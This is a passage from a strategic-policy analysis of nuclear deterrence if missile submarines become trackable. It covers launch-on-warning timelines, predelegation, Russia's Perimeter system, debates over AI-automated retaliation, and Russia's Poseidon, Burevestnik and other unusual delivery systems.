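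Neither government seems to have cited easier detection of submarines as a reason for these decisions. Macron spoke of "multiple threats" and the spread of nuclear weapons, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of "radical uncertainty". Even British advocates of a second system mostly have other reasons. Bowen is mainly concerned about Russia's advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons, and Watkins and Freer give detection only a short paragraph.

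British officials have played down the danger when asked about it. The Ministry of Defence (2021) told a member of the public that underwater drones and better satellites did not make the deterrent obsolete. In September 2025 a peer asked about a Canadian admiral's warning that the oceans might become "effectively transparent". According to Parallel Parliament's *Submarines* (2025), the defence minister Lord Coaker acknowledged increasing threats underwater and said they informed submarine design, but did not say whether he agreed with the admiral.

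These assurances are weak evidence, because a worried government would have reason to give them too. The ministry says it keeps its assessments secret because they would help an enemy. Britain's spending is better evidence. The country is buying submarines meant to serve until the 2060s, which suggests its leaders expect them to stay hidden or at least to remain defensible.

### Choices that remain

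Britain could try to keep more boats at sea, as Chatham House's *The second failed Trident test* (2024) suggests. If it takes four submarines to keep one on patrol, keeping two on patrol would take about eight, although the US Navy keeps more than half of its larger fleet at sea. The extra boats would have to wait for the Dreadnoughts and compete with new attack submarines for skilled workers, and one new kind of sensor could still expose every boat on patrol.

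Britain could spread the risk across more submarines. The Cabinet Office estimated that 10 to 18 attack submarines could share nuclear and conventional duties. An enemy that did not know which ones carried nuclear missiles would have to track them all. But this fleet would need the new cruise-missile warhead, and a nuclear-armed submarine could do little conventional work in a crisis.

Britain could act sooner by keeping its one patrolling submarine in defended waters near Scotland, from which Trident can easily reach Moscow. But it has few escorts to guard those waters. Westminster Brief's *Royal Navy* lists five Astute-class attack submarines in service and two under construction, and the navy also needs them for other work. Patrol aircraft and seabed sensors would therefore have to do much of the guarding.

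Relying more on the United States would be quicker. If submarines became trackable everywhere, the United States would still have silos and bombers to back its promise to defend Europe. But Britain and France keep their own weapons partly in case an enemy doubts that promise. Watkins and Freer think fears of American abandonment are exaggerated, but they worry about a war in which China occupies most of Washington's attention. Putting more American nuclear bombs on British aircraft would not help with that, since an American president would still have to authorize their use.

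Plans for a shared European nuclear force have failed before. In the early 1960s NATO members discussed a fleet of 25 ships, each with eight nuclear missiles and a crew from at least three countries. Britain then proposed a force combining most of its own nuclear weapons with an equal number of American ones, subject to national vetoes. Both plans failed, largely because they did not settle who would control the weapons. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary at the time, concluded that there was "no hardware solution to the quintessentially political problem of nuclear sharing".

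Britain and France could share some of the work without sharing the decision to fire. They could plan their patrols together, guard each other's submarines as they left port, or jointly develop an air-launched missile. The 2013 review found that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not prevent cooperation on a missile. Britain would still need its own warhead, which is the part that takes longest to develop.

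The last choice is to accept a less certain deterrent. If Russia had a 90% chance of sinking the British submarine, it would still face a 10% chance of losing Moscow and other cities. The Cabinet Office argues that the damage needed to deter an attacker depends on how much it wants to attack, and few of Russia's aims in Britain could justify that risk. Russia would also have to be confident that Britain's allies would stay out. The greater danger is that British leaders who doubted their submarine would survive might give way in a crisis before anyone attacked it. An enemy might also push harder if it expected them to give way.

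For the first decade or two, Britain would probably have to accept that uncertainty while guarding its submarine more closely and relying on its allies. It would have a better choice later only if it started work early on a second warhead. The Council on Geostrategy estimates that a nuclear-armed cruise missile would cost £11 billion to £14 billion over 20 years, and the scientists who would design its warhead are already working on the Astraea warhead. The government has agreed that during the current Parliament it will begin defining what should follow the Dreadnought submarines. If it waits for proof that submarines are trackable before including a second system in those plans, it could spend more than 20 years without one.

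## Launching sooner, delegating authority and automating retaliation

New submarines, mobile launchers and warheads take years to build, but a government can change its launch orders in days. It can plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect an attack, allow subordinates to fire if they lose contact with their leaders, or automate part of the decision. These changes are inexpensive and would tempt a government that had just learned its submarines could be tracked, but they also leave less time to discover a mistake.

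The United States and Russia keep their silo missiles ready to launch during an attack because silos are easy to target. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START arms-control treaty for the United States, argues that submarines would come under the same "use-or-lose" pressure if an enemy could find them, and every force would then have to stand on high alert. She thinks the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could all lose the ability to hide their forces at about the same time, in the 2040s, a condition she calls "transparency parity".

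### What waiting would cost

Suppose a Russian attack left 40 of the 400 American silo missiles, with one warhead each, and submarines at sea carried another 720 warheads. Leaving bombers aside, a president whose submarines were safe could fire about 1,120 warheads on warning or 760 after waiting, so waiting would lose about a third of them. If the attack also destroyed the submarines, the president could fire 400 warheads on warning or 40 after waiting, a loss of nine-tenths. A president who cared only about deterrence might accept that loss, because 40 warheads could still kill millions of people, but one who doubted that even those 40 would survive might launch on warning.

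Hidden submarines also let a president postpone the decision to retaliate. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), James Winnefeld proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". He used to command NORAD, the American and Canadian organisation that watches for missile attacks. A president who was unsure about a warning could order retaliation to begin a few hours later, then cancel the order if the alarm turned out to be false. If the president died in a real attack, the surviving forces would carry out the order.

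This would reduce the risk of both disasters that worry Winnefeld: failing to answer a real attack and answering one that never happened. But the retaliation would come mainly from submarines, so if they became trackable, the United States would lose much of its best alternative to a rushed decision.

### Where the minutes go

A land-based intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target and a submarine-launched missile about 15, according to Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might take less than ten.

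*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what Americans would have to do in that time. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets almost at once and send the data to several command centres. Crews there judge whether the attack is real and bring in increasingly senior officials, up to the president. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can detect land-based missiles about ten minutes after launch. The president hears a briefing, chooses from prepared options or decides to wait, and proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The command centre can send out the order a minute later, and silo crews can fire as little as two minutes after they receive it.

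The missiles must also be clear of their silos before the enemy's warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, published in part by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American silo missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The time left to decide is therefore the flight time of the enemy's warheads minus the time needed for warning, briefing and escape. The table assumes that officials need three minutes to reach and brief the president, and that a submarine attack leaves time for only a three-minute assessment, based mostly on satellite data.

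| Minutes needed | Land-based missile | Submarine missile | Submarine missile from near the coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| Detecting and assessing the attack | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order, launching and getting clear | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Left to decide | 10 | 2 | None (5 too few) |

Published estimates for the 30-minute case are lower. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) gives the president less than ten minutes, including the briefing, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates two to three minutes at best. The estimates differ mainly in how much time they allot to the earlier steps. An attacker who blinded the warning satellites first would shorten the time further.

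American silos are far inland, so a missile fired from near the coast would reach Washington well before one could reach the silos. An attacker might use a few such missiles to kill the president while slower ones were still flying towards the silos. Winnefeld thinks getting a usable order from a successor would then be very difficult. Submarines helped create this problem. In 1968 a history written for the US Strategic Air Command suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos.

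### Why a tracked submarine may get no warning

A missile submarine is badly suited to launch on warning. Knight-Boyle estimates that its missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the crew received an order, compared with two minutes for silo missiles. Suppose an enemy fired land-based missiles at a submarine's known position. Warning and briefing would take 13 minutes, sending the order one and preparing the missiles 15, which would leave the president one minute out of 30 to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the preparation time at 12 minutes, which would leave four. Both figures assume that the crew is listening and already at the right depth.

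A torpedo would give even less warning. It produces no rocket plume for satellites to detect, and at 50 knots it covers five nautical miles in six minutes. Even a crew that received a launch order the moment an enemy fired would not have time to carry it out. The submarine's sonar might detect the torpedo, but the government might not learn for hours that the submarine had been lost, because missile submarines avoid transmitting.

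High alert would therefore do little for a submarine with an enemy close behind it. The government would feel pressure to use the submarine's missiles before any attack, when it learned that the enemy was following its boats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines could make pre-emptive strikes more attractive. He thinks the danger would be worse if states also automated their launch decisions.

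Gottemoeller considers a perfectly timed disarming strike far-fetched, so a government in this position would still have reason to wait. But she adds that American planners have prepared for such a strike for almost 70 years without knowing how real the danger was.

### When the warning is wrong

A state that launches on warning relies on its sensors and on the people who interpret them. Both have failed several times.

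| Date | Apparent threat | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Training data in live warning computers |
| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty computer chip |
| 26 September 1983 | American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from clouds towards Soviet satellites |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible submarine-launched missile near Russia | A Norwegian research rocket |
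| 13 January 2018 | A missile heading for Hawaii | An emergency worker who pressed the wrong button |

The Hawaii alarm went to the public. The military quickly confirmed that it had detected no missile, but the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones. The 1983 alarm was more dangerous because Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation if the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had reported it. He suspected a computer error and decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Delegating Destruction*, 2026).

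How far a leader should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Let *r* be the chance of a real attack on a given day, and *f* the chance of a false alarm convincing enough to reach the leader. If every real attack sets off an alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is *r*/(*r* + *f*). Suppose *f* is one in 100,000. In calm times, with *r* at one in a million, an alarm has a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis raises *r* to one in a thousand, an alarm has a 99% chance of being real.

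Leaders who thought their submarines were trackable would probably assume a higher *r*, because they would expect the enemy to gain more by striking first. The same false alarm would then look more convincing, even if the enemy had no plan to attack.

Computers can reinforce such a mistake. In an earlier version of their study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their fears. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

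### Orders given in advance

Under launch on warning, a national leader still makes the decision during the attack. Predelegation means authorizing subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. A state might do this if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders or cut their communications before they could give an order.

The United States began delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when its warning systems and communications were poor. In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the country. Three years later he approved instructions that let certain commanders answer a major attack if they could not reach him in time. According to Knight-Boyle, another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and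 China if the president died or disappeared during an attack.

American officials gradually decided that predelegation was too dangerous. In January 1961 National Security Adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the president. President Lyndon Johnson changed the Furtherance orders in 1968, partly so that commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. The last formal predelegation that Knight-Boyle identifies ended in 1992. Until 1997, some submarine crews could still physically launch their missiles without a code from outside. To restore that ability, Washington would have to remove the locks or give crews the codes before they sailed.

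Britain still uses a form of predelegation. Each new prime minister writes identical letters of last resort to the commanders of the four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. Prime ministers keep their instructions secret, but the reported options are to retaliate, hold fire, put the submarine under an ally's command or leave the choice to the commander. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

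These letters tell a submarine's commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. If an enemy could track the submarine, Britain might lose its missiles while the prime minister was still alive. To deal with that, a prime minister would have to let the commander fire when the submarine came under attack. The commander would have a few minutes to decide whether a torpedo was the start of a nuclear war, a conventional attack or a case of mistaken identity. Since the missiles take longer to prepare than a nearby torpedo takes to arrive, he would probably have to fire before he was sure that the enemy had attacked.

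### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Officials could switch it on in a crisis. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, its sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, including radiation, ground tremors and changes in air pressure. If they detected an explosion, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the Soviet leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

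Perimeter combined automation with predelegation, since a person still made the final decision. It could even make launch on warning less tempting, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain alarm. But the system waited for an explosion, so it could use only the weapons that survived the attack. It would not have helped a state that could lose all its missiles in a single strike.

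Perimeter probably still exists. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, as saying that it works and has been improved. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2011 the forces' commander at the time said it was on "combat duty". Both men had an interest in making Russian retaliation look certain, and neither statement establishes how much of the system a person controls today.

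### Whether software should decide

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to consider a system that goes further than Perimeter. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could soon leave a president too little time to decide. The president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and order forces to carry it out. Because it could order a launch before any warhead landed, it could in principle save silo missiles that Perimeter would have lost.

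They also consider three alternatives: building forces that can survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, and putting missiles close enough to rivals that the rivals would have less time to decide too. If submarines became trackable, survivable forces would be harder to build, and the other two options are themselves dangerous, so the case they make for automation would be stronger than it was in 2019. But they acknowledge that AI has failed in many ways, and that a system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns a board game by playing it.

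In *Whither Skynet* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes the premise. He points out that Russia's hypersonic gliders are slower than ordinary missiles over long distances, so they would give a president more time, and that cruise missiles near Washington have been a problem for decades. He also notes that some American missile submarines are always at sea, but this point would be much weaker if an enemy could track them.

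O'Brien's objection to the technology does not depend on whether submarines can be tracked. In a board game every piece is visible, but in a crisis an enemy would feed false information to the sensors, and in a war it would destroy some of them. The software would have to determine whether missing data meant a broken cable, a conventional attack or the start of a nuclear one. O'Brien prefers mobile command posts, letters of last resort and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight. These would help keep a decision-maker alive or leave instructions in case he was killed, but they would not protect the submarines.

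A person who can reject false alarms could greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years on average. If software launched automatically each time, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 30 years would be 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. If an officer correctly rejected 99 out of 100 false alarms, the chance would fall to about 3%. Better software might cut false alarms to one a century, but if nobody checked them, the chance would still be about 26%.

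The officer must also be willing to disagree with the machine. Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, especially under stress and time pressure. If the officer in the example rejected only 80% of false alarms, the chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 45%. Requiring a human to approve every launch therefore offers much less protection if that person has two minutes and no independent information.

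AI might still improve warning without controlling the launch, by comparing more sensor data in the time available and finding faults sooner. This would help most if the government gave the president the extra minutes instead of using them to launch faster.

### Threats that leave the decision to a machine

A government might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent as well as to guarantee retaliation. To test whether automation could have this effect, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected such an attack. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

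The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia carrying it out about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They also put the chance of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% of the other group. A second experiment with about 1,060 people used milder wording. The automated threat again seemed more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

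In October 2024 the researchers tested both versions on 117 members of Parliament. The politicians thought the two threats almost equally likely to lead to nuclear use, at about 39%, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat than the other. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was in control, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

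These results are modest evidence that automation could help a state coerce others. The participants were answering a survey and did not have to judge whether Russia was bluffing about the system. The experiments also tested a threat made to protect a conquest, not a last resort for a state that had lost its hidden submarines. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest separately that leaders without a secure second strike might see automation as a way to deter attacks on themselves. If so, trackable submarines would give states a defensive reason to automate in addition to the coercive one.

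### What the nuclear states do now

The United States keeps its silo missiles on high alert and maintains the option to launch them before an attack lands, but no policy requires the president to do so. Only the president can order a launch. In 2022 the government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that AI would speed up decision-making but remain subordinate to people.

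Shanahan found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. However, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists American nuclear communications equipment among the places where AI may already help with diagnostics and reliability. This role is far from control over a launch, but faults in supporting systems can still affect what a president believes.

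Russia also keeps land-based missiles on high alert. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the United States, China, Britain and France have made some form of public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. If its submarines became trackable, Russia could rely more on launch on warning and Perimeter without building either from scratch.

China has traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. It is now building warning satellites and long-range radars, and a government paper in November 2025 listed early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China wants. Orders in a nuclear war would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, China's top military body, to the launch units. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Saalman points out that the 2025 paper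 returned to vaguer wording about "relevant weapon systems".

Chinese leaders still promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They could regard launch on warning as consistent with that promise because it would respond to an attack already under way, but if the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

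## Building uncrewed and unusual delivery systems

A state that doubted its submarines could stay hidden could also put nuclear weapons where an attacker is not looking, or on more vehicles than it can follow. Russia has gone furthest and is testing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. A state could also spread ordinary cruise missiles across many ships, send uncrewed aircraft or submarines on nuclear patrols, or keep warheads in orbit or on the seabed.

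To replace a hidden submarine, any of these weapons would have to survive until its owner decided to use it, receive the order and reach its target. It would also have to be safe enough to keep for decades without a war.

| System | Would sensors that find submarines find it? | Orders and recall | Main danger in peacetime | Time to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | Probably, while a submarine carries it | Difficult once it is under way | Losing a reactor and warhead at sea | 10 hours to several days |
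| Burevestnik | No, but satellites can find launch sites | Recall uncertain | Reactor accident | About 9 hours over 8,000 km |
| Cruise missiles on many vessels | Yes, but they must find many more vessels | Crew can receive and cancel orders until launch | Warheads on many more ships | Minutes to hours |
| Uncrewed aircraft on patrol | No, but radar may | Possible while the radio link works | Hacking or a crash | Hours |
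| Warheads in orbit | No, but radar and telescopes can | Possible by radio | A satellite out of control | Under 10 minutes from a suitable position |

### Missile defence and a first strike

President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon and Burevestnik in March 2018. He justified them as a response to US missile defence and the US withdrawal from the 1972 treaty that had limited it, as Liang and Karamitsu note in *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025).

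Missile defence alone is a poor reason to build uncrewed or unusual delivery systems. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale's online analysis of disarming strikes, counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If Russia fired all of its roughly 1,800 deployed strategic warheads, the interceptors would stop about 24. But if a first strike had left Russia only 22 warheads, the United States could aim two interceptors at each. Each warhead would then have about a 20% chance of getting through (0.45²), so Russia could expect to land four or five. Decoys would raise that number, and more interceptors would lower it.

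The defences therefore matter mainly after a successful first strike. Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that Russian leaders fear that long-range conventional weapons and missile defences could together neutralise their deterrent. Poseidon and Burevestnik respond to both threats, but they help much more against the defences than against a first strike. Each could avoid interceptors built to stop ballistic missiles, but an enemy might still destroy it before launch.

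### Poseidon

Nilsen (2026) writes in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that Poseidon is 24 metres long and can reportedly travel 10,000 kilometres at depths of up to 1,000 metres. He describes it as a second-strike weapon for use against American coastal targets after the opening phase of a nuclear war. In late October 2025 Putin announced that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's reactor had run for "a certain period of time", but he did not say how far it had travelled.

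Days later Putin announced that both weapons were ready for deployment, according to Cole's *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (2026). But in July 2026 he said that Poseidon was still in its final stage of development, according to the Russian business daily Ведомости in *Путин* (2026). The Khabarovsk, the first submarine built to carry Poseidon regularly, began sea trials that August and can reportedly carry six. Russia has started building a second submarine of the class and plans a third. Russian military analysts expect the first Poseidon patrols before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026).

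Outsiders have much better evidence for the submarine than for the weapon. Cole finds little independently verified information about whether Poseidon works as an operational system. In *Signal and Substance*, the consultancy Grey Dynamics judges that Russia's new exotic weapons are years from being credibly operational. One short run under nuclear power would be a real achievement, but it would not show that Poseidon can cross an ocean and find a harbour.

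Poseidon would also be vulnerable if submarines became trackable. The Khabarovsk, which carries it, is based on the hull of Russia's Borei-class missile submarines, so a sensor that could find a Borei could probably find the Khabarovsk. An enemy that sank it would destroy all six of its weapons. Work on the Khabarovsk began in 2014 and has continued through years of delay, which suggests that Russian leaders ordered Poseidon for reasons other than expecting to lose the ability to hide submarines.

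Once launched, Poseidon would be harder to stop. The Russian analyst Dmitry Boltenkov says only certain torpedoes could catch it at its reported speed of 60 to 70 knots, and only with great luck. But a vehicle moving that fast is likely to be loud, and the naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputes Putin's claim that it is quiet. Sutton also doubts a Russian report that Poseidon might use AI to evade pursuers. He expects it to take a simple, fairly direct route because that would be more reliable.

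At 70 knots, Poseidon would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from Bear Island in the Barents Sea. At a quieter 10 knots, the longer journey would take nearly 17 days. A late strike could still deter, since an attacker gains little if New York is destroyed on the third day of the war instead of the first. But the delay could make the war harder to end, because the two governments might agree to stop fighting while a Poseidon was still on its way. If Russia could not recall it, it could still destroy the city after the agreement. A recall signal could prevent that, but an enemy might try to imitate it.

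Boltenkov suggests that Poseidon could instead wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* also mentions reports of a seabed launcher. A motionless weapon would be a better answer to trackable submarines, because it makes very little noise for passive sonar to detect. But Russia would need a signal that could reach the weapon through deep water, and a way to know that it still worked and that nobody had tampered with it. A cable would help with both, but an enemy could cut the cable or follow it to the weapon.

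Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green think Poseidon would add little to Russia's deterrent, because it cannot reach inland command centres, missile silos or cities. They assume that Russia wants to threaten all of these. A government that had lost nearly all its other nuclear forces and only needed to threaten a few large cities would value Poseidon more, especially if its enemy's largest cities were on the coast.

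### Burevestnik

General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, reported that a Burevestnik missile flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours on 21 October 2025. That is an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner. The Defence Ministry released no footage, but the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, believes this was apparently the missile's first successful long-endurance test, according to Cole. At least 13 earlier tests had produced only two partial successes.

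Putin then announced that testing of the Burevestnik cruise missile was complete. Ten months later, two aircraft that record missile test data had arrived at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests the missile, and support ships were rehearsing nearby, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its "flying Chornobyl" Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). These preparations suggest that the missile is still in development, as does Putin's statement in October 2025 that the armed forces still needed to work out how to use it.

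Sonar networks would not help find Burevestnik, but satellites might find its launchers. In September 2024 the analyst Decker Eveleth used satellite images to identify a possible launch site beside a nuclear warhead store at Vologda, nearly 500 kilometres from Moscow. If he is right, missiles based there would be as exposed as those in silos, and Russia would have no more time to decide whether to launch them.

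Burevestnik would fly low to avoid radar and could approach from an unexpected direction. But at its average test speed, an 8,000-kilometre flight would take more than eight and a half hours, during which fighters could shoot it down if they found it. Gerasimov said the missile could strike "highly protected targets at any distance", as Novaya Gazeta Europe reports in *Russia announces successful test of Burevestnik intercontinental nuclear missile* (2025). Missile silos are highly protected, but an enemy could empty them long before Burevestnik arrived, so command bunkers would be more plausible targets.

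Burevestnik's reactor makes the missile dangerous to Russia itself. An explosion at a test site near Nyonoksa in August 2019, which observers commonly link to Burevestnik, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. Two more people died later, probably from radiation sickness. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that he knew of no monitoring network that had detected radiation after the flights from Novaya Zemlya. He added that this did not rule out a radioactive trail, partly because detection depends on the wind.

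### Cruise missiles on many vessels

A state could avoid new reactors by putting nuclear cruise missiles on ordinary warships and attack submarines. An enemy planning a disarming strike would then have to follow many vessels it could previously ignore. For example, if only six of 30 capable vessels carried nuclear missiles, an enemy that could follow 20 without knowing which were armed would have about a 6.5% chance of following all six. If it could follow all 30, the unarmed vessels would offer much less protection, though the enemy would still need enough weapons to attack them all.

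Russia already has suitable missiles. Its ships and submarines carry the Kalibr, which can have a conventional or nuclear warhead. Cole lists the faster Zircon, which frigates and submarines can launch, among Russia's nuclear-capable weapons. Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Nuclear Submarine Perm, First Standard Carrier of Zircon Missiles* (2026) reports that the Russian navy commissioned the Perm, an attack submarine for the Pacific Fleet, in November 2026. The Perm is the first submarine to carry the Zircon as standard, according to the article. Russia also uses these missiles in conventional war, so it would have reason to buy them even if its ballistic-missile submarines were safe.

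Russian ships carrying shorter-range missiles would add little protection against a surprise attack while their nuclear warheads stayed ashore. Analysts have thought that Russia keeps the warheads for its shorter-range weapons in central depots, and Kristensen and colleagues see no sign that it normally fits them to missiles. An enemy could therefore attack the depots instead of searching for the ships. Putin said in December 2024 that these forces should be on constant alert, but it is unclear whether he meant the warheads or only the launchers. Moving warheads onto ships in a crisis would take time, and an enemy that noticed might think Russia was preparing to strike.

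Keeping the warheads at sea would solve that problem, but it would put nuclear weapons on vessels that visit foreign ports, escort convoys and get into confrontations with other navies. Surface ships would also be easy to find from space. The submarines would hide better, but would have to come within cruise-missile range of their targets.

The crews would at least keep physical control of the warheads and could check an order before carrying it out. But an enemy navy that sank an attack submarine could not be sure whether it had destroyed part of the other side's nuclear deterrent, and a country that saw a cruise missile coming could not tell whether its warhead was nuclear or conventional. At its claimed speed of Mach 9, a Zircon missile would cover 500 kilometres in about three minutes, so an opponent might reasonably see a submarine carrying such missiles off its coast as preparation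 for a first strike on its leaders.

### Patrols without a crew

A ballistic missile already flies itself after launch. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green worry more about uncrewed vehicles that patrol with nuclear weapons and return, because no crew is aboard to guard the weapons or refuse a suspicious order.

They expect a state to accept more of this risk the less it trusts its second strike. A state that can retaliate anyway loses little by rejecting automation, but one that expects to lose its crewed forces in the first hour has to weigh a possible accident against having no deterrent at all. They also mention that a ruler who fears a coup might prefer machines that a few trusted people can control.

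A bomber already in the air can survive an attack on its base, and an uncrewed one could stay up longer. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have stayed up for 80. At those durations, keeping one aircraft aloft for 30 days would take 18 crewed flights or nine uncrewed ones. But a cheap drone would be less likely to survive air defences, and an enemy could watch for it with radar. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

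An uncrewed underwater carrier could be smaller than a missile submarine, and a navy might afford more of them. It would also be much harder to control. Its designers would have to decide what it should do if it lost contact with its government. If it were programmed to return home, an enemy could end its patrol by jamming its communications. If it waited for an order, an enemy could disarm it by killing the leaders who could give one. If it fired, a broken transmitter might start a nuclear war, as with other forms of automatic retaliation. A British submarine commander can use his own judgement before opening the prime minister's letter of instructions, but an uncrewed carrier would have to rely on software.

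Hacking creates a similar dilemma, because a radio link that lets the owner recall the vehicle also gives an intruder a way in. Without the link, the owner can't recall the vehicle, and someone could still tamper with its software during maintenance. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* cites the American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011, which gave Iran access to its technology. The accident would have been far worse if the drone had carried a nuclear weapon. In the most extreme case the paper describes, a third party takes over one state's nuclear vehicle and uses it to attack another state.

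Buying many carriers would make it harder for an enemy to find them all, but it would also give the state more carriers to keep track of and make these accidents more likely. If each of 30 carriers had a 1% chance a year of getting out of control, the chance of losing control of at least one would be about 26% a year.

In 2019 the three researchers thought neural networks were too easy to fool to be used independently in nuclear operations, and they expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt them slowly. AI has improved greatly since then, so an uncrewed vehicle could now do much more without help. Control of the warhead is a separate issue, and SIPRI describes growing uncertainty about how far states are integrating AI into nuclear command and communications. The American, Chinese, British and French commitments to human control mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government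 could therefore send a warhead to sea without a crew and still keep its commitment, as long as a person gave the order to fire.

Russian and American behavior fits the argument reasonably well. Russia, which worries openly about its ability to retaliate, has kept developing Poseidon since 2019. American commanders have been much more reluctant to adopt uncrewed delivery systems. General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber, although its design reportedly allows flight without one. But two countries are a small sample, and Russia has other motives too. If the argument is right, American caution depends partly on confidence in the submarines and may weaken if that confidence falls.

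### Weapons in orbit or placed in advance

Warheads in orbit would be easy to command by radio, but they would be poor replacements for hidden submarines because satellites follow predictable paths that other countries can watch. A warhead in low orbit would also spend most of its time out of reach of any particular target, so a state would need many of them to be sure of a prompt strike.

Orbital nuclear weapons would be more useful for attacking first. In pimpale's scenario, a country with a lead in AI disguises them as something harmless, such as a data centre in space, and can hit inland targets in under ten minutes. The disguise would have to survive years of espionage, and putting nuclear weapons in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

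A German warning in November 2026 concerned a suspected Russian satellite armed with a nuclear warhead. Militarnyi's *Russia Has Nuclear Satellite Ready for Launch by End of 2026* (2026) reports that Western intelligence believes Russia has developed the satellite and could launch it before the end of the year. The Kremlin denies this. American officials have described the suspected programme as a threat to other satellites, so it would not replace a missile submarine. It does illustrate the safety problem, because a Russian satellite that analysts connect with the programme appeared to be spinning out of control in April 2025. Nobody has reported a warhead on board, but a government with armed satellites would have to plan for losing control of one.

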